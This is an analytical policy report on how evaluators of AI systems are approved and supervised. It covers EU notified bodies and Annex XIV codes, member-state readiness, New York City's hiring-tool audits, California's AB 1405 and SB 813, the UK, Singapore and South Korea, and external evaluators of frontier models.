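An accreditor needs a standard to examine the applicant against, and the AI Act does not name one. The Act provides only that a body that meets the relevant harmonised standards is presumed to meet the requirements of Article 31, as far as those standards cover them. European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditors, addresses this question across EU product law by specifying which standards in the ISO/IEC 17000 series it prefers for different assessment procedures.

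The product-certification standard, ISO/IEC 17065, is the better match for Annex VII, which combines an audit of the provider with an examination of each AI system. A body accredited under ISO/IEC 17065 has to reach a decision about a product and can use audits and laboratory tests as evidence.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that audit management systems, covers only the management-system audit. It suits product procedures that rely on quality assurance alone, such as Module H. If the product contains high-risk AI, however, Article 43(3) also requires an examination of the AI system's technical documentation, which the standard does not cover. A body accredited only to ISO/IEC 17021-1 would have to prove by other means that it can carry out this examination.

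### The codes in Annex XIV

A notified body may assess only the types of AI system for which it is designated. The Omnibus added a list of 22 codes to the Act, as Annex XIV, so that these types are described the same way everywhere. Applicants must use the codes in their applications, and notifying authorities must use them in their notifications.

The codes come in three groups. The eleven AIP codes each stand for one product law in Section A of Annex I. For example, AIP 0106 covers AI in radio equipment and AIP 0111 covers AI in medical devices. The three AIB codes cover biometrics, with separate codes for remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. The eight AIH codes describe the technology. Five cover ordinary machine learning, divided mostly by the kind of data the system processes. The other three cover older rule-based systems, generative AI, and "emerging" technologies,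 which include AI agents.

A body combines a code for the use with one or more codes for the technology. For the ticket-counter software, the Copenhagen company would need AIB 0203 for emotion recognition and AIH 0204 for systems that process images and video. With AIB 0203 alone, it would have shown that it understands the software's purpose, but not that it understands the technology inside it. The codes it needs change if the provider changes the product.

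| Version of the software | Codes the body would need |
|---|---|
| Labels emotions from video | AIB 0203 and AIH 0204 |
| Also analyses the customer's tone of voice | AIB 0203, AIH 0204 and AIH 0202 (signal and audio data) |
| Runs on a general-purpose AI model | AIB 0203 and AIH 0301 (generative AI and general-purpose models) |
| Becomes a medical device that looks for signs of depression in video | AIP 0111 and AIH 0204 |

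The third row follows from the heading above the machine-learning codes, which excludes generative and general-purpose AI. If a provider replaces its own video model with a general-purpose one, its notified body could therefore no longer have the right code. The body would have to apply for an extension, which under Article 36 requires the same application and notification steps as a first designation. The last row doesn't include the biometric code because a system that falls under both a product law and Annex III follows the product law's procedure.

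The codes are broad. AIH 0204 covers both chest scans and faces at a counter, so the companion code has to distinguish them. AIH 0401 covers AI agents and any other technologies that emerge later, so a notifying authority learns little from it about what expertise to look for. The Commission can add, remove or move codes by delegated act.

The authority in charge may also differ for the third row, because the Commission is responsible for assessing many of the systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. BSI complained that the Commission's original proposal said only that the AI Office "may" entrust these assessments to notified bodies. Under the final text, the Commission "shall" do so. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays it directly. If the body performs badly, the Commission can withdraw the task at once. BSI also asked for clear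 criteria for choosing among notified bodies, but the new article contains none.

### Supervision and loss of a designation

The notifying authority keeps monitoring a body after designating it. If it has good reason to think that the body no longer meets Article 31 or neglects its duties, it must investigate and let the body respond. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The body then has 10 days to inform the providers concerned. The authority must secure the body's files, assess how the failure affects certificates already issued, and report to the Commission and the other member states within three months.

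A body may also stop assessing AI systems voluntarily. If it plans to stop, it must give providers at least a year's notice. Its certificates can stay valid for nine months after it stops, but only if another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility for the systems they cover. That second body must complete a full assessment of those systems within the nine months. A provider might struggle to find a replacement if only a handful of bodies in Europe hold the right combination of codes.

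Article 37 guards against a national authority being too lenient with a body it has approved. The Commission must investigate when there is reason to doubt a body's competence, and the national authority must provide relevant information on request. If the member state then fails to act, the Commission can itself suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation. The Commission must also bring the notified bodies together in a coordination group, and Article 38 requires each notifying authority to ensure that the bodies it has notified take part. One purpose of such a group is to keep bodies from treating the same kind of system very differently.

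### Bodies from outside the EU

An evaluator in the United States or Japan cannot apply under these rules. Article 39 allows a body from a non-EU country to act as a notified body only if that country has an agreement with the EU. The body must also meet the requirements of Article 31 or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

Without an agreement, the practical alternative is to set up a company inside the EU and apply through it. BSI already works this way for other products. Its headquarters are in the United Kingdom, but its EU notified body is a Dutch company in Amsterdam.

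### Can existing product bodies apply just once?

Many of the most likely applicants are already designated to assess medical devices, lifts or radio equipment. The Omnibus is meant to spare them a second full examination by letting them submit one application and undergo one assessment for both the product law and the AI Act. The authority that handles the product law also handles the AI application, unless the member state decides otherwise. A body designated under several product laws needs to apply only once, and its AI designation then counts for all of them.

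The offer applies only "where the relevant Union harmonisation legislation provides for" a single application and a unified assessment. BSI pointed out that the Medical Devices Regulation does not provide for these, since it requires an application to specify assessment activities as that regulation defines them. The preamble to the Omnibus names the two medical device regulations as examples of laws under which the procedure could be available, but only "where such an application and procedure is established". Until legislators amend the medical device rules, the bodies with perhaps the most AI products to assess will have to apply separately.

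The Omnibus lets any existing notified body reuse the documents and certificates from its earlier designations to speed up the new one. BSI argued that authorities should go further and treat the AI designation as an extension of scope, examining only what is new, mainly AI expertise and the ability to assess training and test data. This would save time, and BSI would benefit commercially. The proposal is still sensible where the product law's rules on independence and integrity match those of the AI Act, because a second examination of the same rules would add little. BSI itself lists several points where the two differ, including cybersecurity and the expertise of legal staff.

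### The interim power

Under Article 43(3), any body notified under a Section A product law can check AI in those products against the AI Act's technical requirements without waiting for an AI designation. A medical device body could, for example, assess software that marks suspected tumours. This power does not extend to the ticket-counter software, because no product law covers it, so anyone who wants to assess biometric systems when the rules start on 2 December 2027 will need a full designation by then.

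A body has this power only if an authority has already assessed it, in the procedure under the product law, against four paragraphs of Article 31. These cover independence, the ban on outside involvement and consultancy, professional integrity and competence, and in-house expertise. BSI accepted that authorities had in effect examined independence, impartiality and integrity. But it said that no authority could have examined staff expertise under the AI Act, because the Act did not exist at the time. A medical device body had to show that its staff could assess medical devices.

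Under the final text, the existing notification serves as the evidence. Every properly notified product body qualifies on a generous reading, but few do on a strict one, because examining people who assess hip implants does not show whether they understand training data. The generous reading better fits the purpose of an interim power, but it means a manufacturer could obtain its AI assessment from people whose knowledge of AI no authority has ever checked.

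The wording leaves another gap. The interim power covers the technical requirements in Section 2 of the Act's high-risk chapter, but the same article now also requires an assessment of the provider's quality management system, which falls under Section 3. Legislators presumably wanted product bodies to assess both, but they did not state this in the Act.

### What happens on 28 January 2028?

Product bodies that use the interim power must apply for a full AI designation by 28 January 2028. The high-risk rules for AI in products start on 2 August 2028. Whether these bodies may keep working between those dates depends on how one reads the law.

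Article 43(3) sets a deadline for the application but no end date for the power to assess AI systems. On its wording, a medical device body that applies in time can continue assessing them while the authority considers its application. Recital 18, in the preamble, instead says that the bodies should have this power "for 18 months from 27 July 2026", which would end it in late January 2028.

If the recital is right, the power will expire before the rules it was meant to support take effect. From February 2028, only bodies with a full designation could assess AI in products. A body that applied on the last permitted day could not do so until its national authority had examined it and the other member states had had a chance to object. As the August deadline approached, manufacturers of new AI devices would be competing for the few bodies already designated. The grace period covers existing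 models, so the shortage would mainly delay new products and significant redesigns.

The article should prevail. In EU law, a recital can help explain an ambiguous provision but cannot add a limit that is not in the provision. The recital's version also makes little practical sense, because hardly any manufacturer needs the assessment before August 2028. If the rules for products had started on 2 August 2027, as originally planned, an 18-month period would at least have covered their first months.

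The recital and the article also differ on the deadline. Under the recital, bodies can apply for designation "at any time during and after these 18 months", while under the article, bodies notified under product laws "shall apply" by the date. The most likely reading is that a body that misses the date may still apply but loses the interim power while it waits. The article does not state this, nor does it specify what happens to a body whose application fails. BSI had asked the legislators to clarify what product bodies may do during the interim period. Notified bodies planning their staffing for 2028 still have no clear answer, which short guidance from the Commission could provide.

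### How far the member states have got

Member states had to name their notifying and market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute counted nine of the 27 that had designated both by 17 June 2026: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve had draft laws, announcements or only one of the two authorities in place. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) similarly found that the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act had eight entries in March.

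The total has probably risen since June, because several laws were then well advanced. Poland's lower house, for example, had passed one on 11 June. But some of the most important countries for certification were not among the nine that were ready. Germany, home of the large TÜV companies, was still working on its law, as was the Netherlands, where BSI has its EU notified body. A Dutch draft from April 2026 would give the job to ten authorities.

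Member states' arrangements for approving these bodies differ considerably. Germany plans to have the authorities that already approve bodies under each product law take on the AI work for those products. Applicants would deal with officials who know their sector, but a company that certifies several kinds of product might deal with several authorities. The federal cabinet adopted a bill on 10 February 2026 that names the Bundesnetzagentur as both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority.

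Hungary has made its national accreditation authority the notifying authority, so one organisation can both judge an applicant's competence and give it legal standing. This should be quick, but it removes one of the two separate reviews that other countries provide. Within the authority, people who did not assess the applicant must still make the final decision. In Cyprus, the Commissioner of Communications both approves notified bodies and polices AI systems on the market. If a certified system turns out to be dangerous, the Commissioner may have to ask whether the office was wrong to approve the body that certified it.

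A national authority is only the first requirement. Providers also need enough bodies to complete the designation process. Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, said in May 2026 that designation procedures might begin in early 2027. This implies that no medical device body had an AI designation at that point, and makes a designation by December 2026 unlikely.

Coordination among the authorities is also at an early stage. The AI Office's *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups*, a letter to member states, sets up a standing group of notifying authorities under the AI Board, where the states coordinate their work on the Act. Each country sends one technical representative and a substitute to the group, which is supposed to exchange experience on questions about notified bodies. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, reports that assessment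 before sale was on the Board's agenda on 17 September. The Board met again on 18 November. The documents the European Commission lists as endorsed by the Board deal with medical devices, codes of practice and standards, and none covers how a notifying authority should assess an applicant.

### Is there enough time?

The notified bodies have warned for some time that the schedule is too short for them to be designated and then assess devices. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported earlier that some member states were behind in appointing the authorities that designate them. Team-NB made the argument in more detail in May 2026, after it became clear that the rules for medical devices would start on 2 August 2028. It said that legislators had extended the deadline by one year, although almost two years had already passed "largely unused".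 If designations started in early 2027, less than two years would remain for authorities to designate the bodies and for the bodies then to assess the devices.

Team-NB also said that late standards would complicate each assessment, and that member states would probably apply the procedures differently. It expected bottlenecks towards the end of the period and, if policies did not change, "a failed implementation" of the Act for medical devices. As a trade association, it has an interest in lighter designation procedures for its members. But the independent count of national authorities supports its complaint about lost time, and its members have already been through a slow round of designations under the medical device rules.

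The delay was one of the legislators' reasons for the Omnibus. Besides granting the extra year, they made designation easier and let product bodies start without it. They also set fixed dates for the rules to start, rejecting the Commission's idea of tying the start to the availability of standards. BSI had asked for fixed dates because bodies hesitate to invest in AI expertise if they do not know when anyone will need it.

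The Annex XIV codes have been in force since July 2026, so existing authorities do not need to wait for them before accepting applications. The interim power could relieve most of the pressure on medical devices, provided that authorities follow the article's wording and interpret its condition generously. The unified assessment will do little for those devices unless the medical device rules change.

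The risk is greater for biometrics, because its rules start eight months earlier and the interim power does not apply to it. A body that wants to assess stadium cameras in December 2027 has about a year to find staff, obtain accreditation or assemble other proof, and get approval from a national authority that may not exist yet.

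## How do other countries decide who may evaluate AI systems?

New York City has required outside audits of some AI hiring tools since July 2023, but it does not approve the auditors. California passed two laws on approving auditors in September 2026, before it had any general requirement for private companies to have their AI audited. The UK, Singapore and South Korea rely mainly on voluntary evaluation. None of these arrangements gives an evaluator the power of an EU notified body, whose certificate some providers need before they can sell their systems. The arrangements differ in who approves the evaluator and by what criteria, who pays, and what happens if the evaluator is wrong.

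### New York City's independent auditors

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that scores or selects job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, employers that use such software must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use it.

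Under the city's rules, an independent auditor is a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement. The rules exclude anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or who has a significant financial interest in either. Auditors do not have to pass an examination, be accredited or register, so the employer decides whether its auditor qualifies.

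The city regulates the calculation more closely than it regulates the auditor. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can keep using it under this law after publishing the figure, although the employer may still be breaking other discrimination laws.

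Much else is up to the auditor. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports by 11 auditors, containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. Three quarters of the reports used data on real applicants, but the law lets employers pool their data, and readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. Another 16% used test data. In at least one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results did not clearly reflect how the tool treats people.

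The prescribed impact ratio compares each group with the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1. But 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. The researchers calculated that if a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* more had no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). In the example above, suppose the tool also assessed 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate could be between 40/120 and 60/120. With the men's rate unchanged, the impact ratio could be between 0.67 and 1.

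Applied to the published audits, this method showed that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the missing applicants belong to whichever group is being examined. If the missing applicants instead resemble the known ones, the share falls to 28%. Under either assumption, a published ratio of 0.85 is weaker evidence of fairness than it appears.

One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool on anything. Clients may have dropped tools that did badly, so this does not prove that the auditor was lenient.

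### How New York checked the audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), for which 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers, found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 13 of the reports were distinct. These contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8, but employers with lower ratios had an obvious reason not to publish them.

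Employers judge for themselves whether a tool influences decisions enough to be covered by the law. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the low count how many employers broke the law and how many used tools it doesn't cover. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, DLA Piper reports. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about AI hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department.

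Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of the 17 concerned the auditor's independence. The 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had published audits, so the review could not catch an employer that had not published one.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations before receiving complaints, to study why it received so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected, so their firm could benefit from stricter enforcement.

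If an audit is defective, the employer can face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the auditor has no licence that could be revoked. A dissatisfied employer could sue the auditor or hire a different one, but an applicant rejected by a biased tool has no register of auditors to check and no licensing body to complain to.

### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register for certain auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary designation for evaluators with more specialised expertise.

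CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an entry in the news organisation's legislative database, gives the text of the first law. From 1 January 2029, no one may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. Read literally, the ban could apply to a company's own internal auditors, although the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. The agency can clarify such points by regulation.

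Auditors who register must disclose the standards they apply, the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods, and any accreditations they hold, though they don't need to hold any. The agency will publish this information with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. It does not have to test applicants' competence before registering them.

Registered auditors must assign people who collectively have the necessary skills and, as in New York, may not audit their own work. They also may not assign anyone who worked for the client on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe gaps in the evidence and in the access they received. An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit, but legislators weakened this safeguard, and the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting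 one while they are working on the audit.

Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can refer the case to the state's Attorney General. It can also remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and reporting by following their own professional standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

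Companies may pay their auditors reasonable fees, and the auditors pay annual fees to the state. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that running an earlier version of the system would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover the lower figure and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 a year. That would be a minor expense for a large accounting firm but could keep a small specialist laboratory from registering. The law caps the fees at the reasonable cost of running the system but does not require them to cover all of it.

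### California's verification organisations

SB 813 lets the same agency designate "independent verification organisations", which must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria, according to *SB 813* (2026) in GovBuddy, another legislative database. At a minimum, the agency must consider an organisation's technical staff, its handling of conflicts of interest and its independence from the company it assesses. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods.

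The assessed company may pay market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or terminating a designation, taking into account conflicts of interest, misrepresentations, lapses in cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's competence. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. It sets a deadline for the criteria but none for the first designation, so companies may wait well beyond 2028 for a choice of designated organisations.

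The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original, March 2025 version of a bill under which the Attorney General would designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. No company would have to use one of these organisations, but the bill offered a strong incentive to do so. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, certification would be a defence against liability unless the misconduct was intentional.

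According to the committee's analysis, this would remove a reason to be careful. In its example, a company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and uses it anyway. If one of the company's vehicles killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the developer liable. The analysis also said that certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, considered itself one of the few likely to qualify as certifiers.

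Supporters replied that the technology changes too fast for conventional regulation, and that independent experts could update safety standards more quickly. That is a good argument for using outside experts, but it does not justify letting a mistaken certificate stop an injured person from recovering damages. An association of consumer lawyers pointed out that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good safety standards.

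In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care unless the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators later removed this presumption too, when they replaced the Attorney General's role with a state commission. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

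California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a June version of the bill in which a seven-member commission would have overseen two levels of AI standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to evaluate standards for every industry. Amendments on 24 August also removed the commission and its power to write standards, leaving the Government Operations Agency to set criteria for the evaluators.

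The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, still opposed the bill the next day. It noted that applicants would not need accreditation, minimum experience or independently validated methods. It also argued that it was unclear which standards counted as "identified" for use in court, and that companies might feel pressure to buy audits as a defence against lawsuits. Its members have an interest in avoiding audits, but its criticism of the criteria is fair, and the final law only partly addresses it. The agency must consider existing standards and align its criteria with them as far as practicable, so it could require accreditation but does not have to.

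The alliance also called the scheme premature because California had not decided which AI systems need outside verification. Other business groups, including the Chamber, had opposed AB 1405 on the grounds that AI auditing lacked standards and a framework for governing auditors' conduct. Each point is reasonable, but together they would have the state wait for credible auditors before requiring audits, and wait for audit requirements before approving auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the missing framework was the main obstacle to audit requirements. It also described a federal discussion draft that would license similar organisations to audit developers of the most capable models.

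### The UK's preference for professional standards

The UK government set out its approach in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025. "Assurance" here covers audits, tests and other ways of showing whether an AI system is trustworthy. The government considered certifying or registering the people who do this work, certifying their processes, and accrediting the firms that employ them.

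The government judged that accreditation was premature because an accreditor needs settled standards to check a firm against, and most standards for AI assurance were still developing. It saw professional certification as a more promising start because a profession can agree on ethics and basic skills while its technical methods are still changing. The objection to early accreditation is weaker for audits of AI management systems, since ISO/IEC 42006 already sets requirements for the bodies that certify those systems.

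The roadmap proposed a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information that evaluators need from their clients. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, due to open for applications in spring 2026. These measures do not restrict who may sell assurance. Clients choose and pay their evaluators, and a client that receives bad advice has to rely on contract or negligence law. A voluntary code will change little unless someone can investigate members and expel those who break it.

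### Singapore's work on test methods

Singapore began with practical trials. In 2025 its Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit the authority set up, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms to learn how to test complete applications, such as a customer-service chatbot, in the setting where people use them.

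The pilot's main lessons concerned how to test. Testers had to work out which failures mattered for each application, and they often lacked suitable test data and had to create it. They also examined intermediate steps, because an application's final output alone could hide where an error arose. Many used an AI model to judge another model's answers, which saved time but needed human checks.

The authority used this experience to draft a "starter kit" for testing applications built on large language models, and published it for consultation in May 2025. The draft covered made-up answers, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data and vulnerability to malicious prompts. In July 2025 the authority opened a sandbox to continue matching companies with testers. Neither the pilot nor the kit licensed evaluators, and a tester's mistake had no special legal consequence. Because the participants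 volunteered, the pilot could not show how testing works when a company would rather avoid it.

### South Korea's encouragement of certification

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 30 allows the Ministry of Science and ICT to support voluntary verification and certification, for example by producing guidelines and training specialists. The ministry can also give smaller companies information and financial help. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and energy, must try to obtain verification or certification in advance.

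A duty to make an effort is hard to enforce. Public purchasing may matter more, because Article 30 also tells public bodies to give priority to verified or certified products when they want to use high-impact AI. A hospital supplier could therefore gain sales from a certificate it did not legally need. Article 30 does not itself create a licence for certifiers or a penalty for a mistaken certificate. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, was already certifying the trustworthiness of AI systems before the Act took effect.

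### Approving bodies, people or methods

| Arrangement | Who approves the evaluator | Criteria | Who pays the evaluator | If the evaluator is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | No one | Impartiality and no significant financial interest | Usually the employer or vendor | Employer may face penalties; auditor has no licence to lose |
| California, AB 1405 | State agency registers auditors; compulsory from 2029 | Disclosure, then rules on independence and competence | Usually the audited company | Removal from the register if the auditor broke the rules |
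| California, SB 813 | State agency designates organisations | Due by 1 January 2028 | Assessed company may pay | Designation may be suspended or terminated |
| UK roadmap | No one yet | Planned code of ethics and skills framework | Client | Contract and negligence law |
| Singapore pilot and starter kit | No one | No licensing criteria; guidance on test methods | No general rule | Contract and negligence law |
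| South Korea, Article 30 | No licence under Article 30 | Voluntary certification schemes set their own | Usually the applicant, with possible state help for small companies | No specific penalty under Article 30 |

Under SB 813, the state approves organisations, as the EU does with notified bodies. The UK plans to start by approving people, and Singapore by approving methods. Approving an organisation lets the state withdraw approval when the work is poor. It does not ensure that two approved organisations measure the same thing, and SB 813 makes consistency harder by letting applicants propose their own metrics. Approving people could make auditors more skilled, but a skilled auditor can still work for a firm that depends on one large client.

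New York City's experience shows the limits of specifying only a method. The city prescribed a simple calculation, but auditors still chose different comparison groups and worked with incomplete data. A better formula would help with the choice of comparison groups, but the problem of incomplete data calls for rules on evidence and an authority willing to reject audits that break them.

The city could fix part of this without waiting for accreditation. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish the audits in one place and keep old versions. The researchers had spent hundreds of hours searching for audits, and some employers or auditors had replaced an earlier audit with a new one at the same web address. A public archive would let the department compare an auditor's reports across many clients and see whether any tool ever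 fails, though it would not make the auditor competent.

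## Who is accepted as an outside evaluator of the most capable AI models?

Anyone may test the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, but few people can examine one closely without the developer's consent. In the EU, a developer normally picks its own outside evaluators under a voluntary code. The European Commission can also appoint experts to examine a model, even if the developer objects. Neither route requires evaluators to be accredited.

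### Why notified bodies do not certify these models

The AI Act covers notified bodies in its chapter on high-risk systems, which mostly classifies systems by their purpose. General-purpose models have a separate chapter. A model that writes software, answers medical questions and translates contracts has no single purpose for a notified body to assess it against. Its provider can therefore release it without a certificate, although a company that builds a high-risk product on the model may still need one for the product.

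The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes specifically from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models and that could spread widely. The Act presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

Article 55 requires the providers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other security breaches. The article does not specify whether the provider's own staff or outsiders carry out the evaluations.

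### What the Code of Practice expects

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how a provider can meet these duties. The Code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's effect more strongly, as a presumption of conformity like that offered by a harmonised standard. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means.

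Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must assess at least four dangers: loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Unless an exception applies, Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the signatory's own tests.

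To qualify, an evaluator must have significant expertise in the relevant risk and be skilled and experienced in evaluating models. It must also have suitable information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. For evaluation teams in general, the Code gives examples of adequate expertise, such as a relevant PhD, three years' work in the field, or having designed a widely used evaluation method. The company decides whether an evaluator meets these criteria and must explain its choice in the Model Report, which covers the model's risks. It sends this report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

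The Code has stricter rules on working conditions. The company must give external evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safety restrictions. Evaluators also need computing power and enough time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's replies without the evaluators' permission.

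A company can skip external evaluation for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher, and there must be no known difference that would materially raise the risk. A cheaper, weaker version of last year's flagship model could qualify. If a new flagship is much better at hacking, the company could not use this exemption, at least for cyberattack risk.

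A weakness of this comparison is that outsiders may never have tested the reference model. Any model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The company could then avoid external evaluation of a series of later models by comparing them with one that only it had examined.

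### If the company finds no evaluator

The other exception covers a company that searches for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. The company must start its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. It may then assess the model without an outside evaluator, but it must count the lack of one as an additional source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, it must also justify the exception in its Model Report.

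Such failures are plausible. Suppose 15 providers each release three models a year, and each model needs outside tests for all four dangers. That makes 180 evaluations. If each evaluation takes one team 20 business days, the work would require about 16 teams full-time all year. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face these duties, but they also cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the computing threshold within a few years.

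A shortage also weakens evaluators' incentive to insist on good terms, because a company can release its model without an outside evaluation. The Code tries to prevent abuse by requiring companies to give evaluators adequate access and to start looking for them early. The AI Office would still have to find out whether qualified evaluators were unavailable or had declined because the company's conditions were unreasonable.

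After a model's release, the Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety restrictions. Signatories must publish their criteria for selecting these evaluators. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules on matters such as user data and public safety, and they normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. The Code sets no such time limit for tests before release. It lets evaluators control publication of those results, but only within the confidentiality terms they have accepted.

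### When the Commission chooses the evaluator

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may demand access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine, which can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

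Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, the Commission can ask for access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and to the infrastructure that hosts it. Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also have the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. Few voluntary arrangements offer evaluators terms close to these.

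The Commission can find experts by publishing a call with selection criteria, and it may use the applicants to build a standing list from which it later appoints people without a new competition. It can also appoint members of the Act's Scientific Panel directly or buy evaluation services through public procurement. The regulation contains no fixed list of qualifications beyond the Act's general requirements of expertise, independence and ability to work objectively, so who qualifies depends largely on the criteria in each call.

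To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably necessary because many people with experience of testing frontier models gained it by working for or with the developers. But the Commission must then decide how much past income from a developer should disqualify someone.

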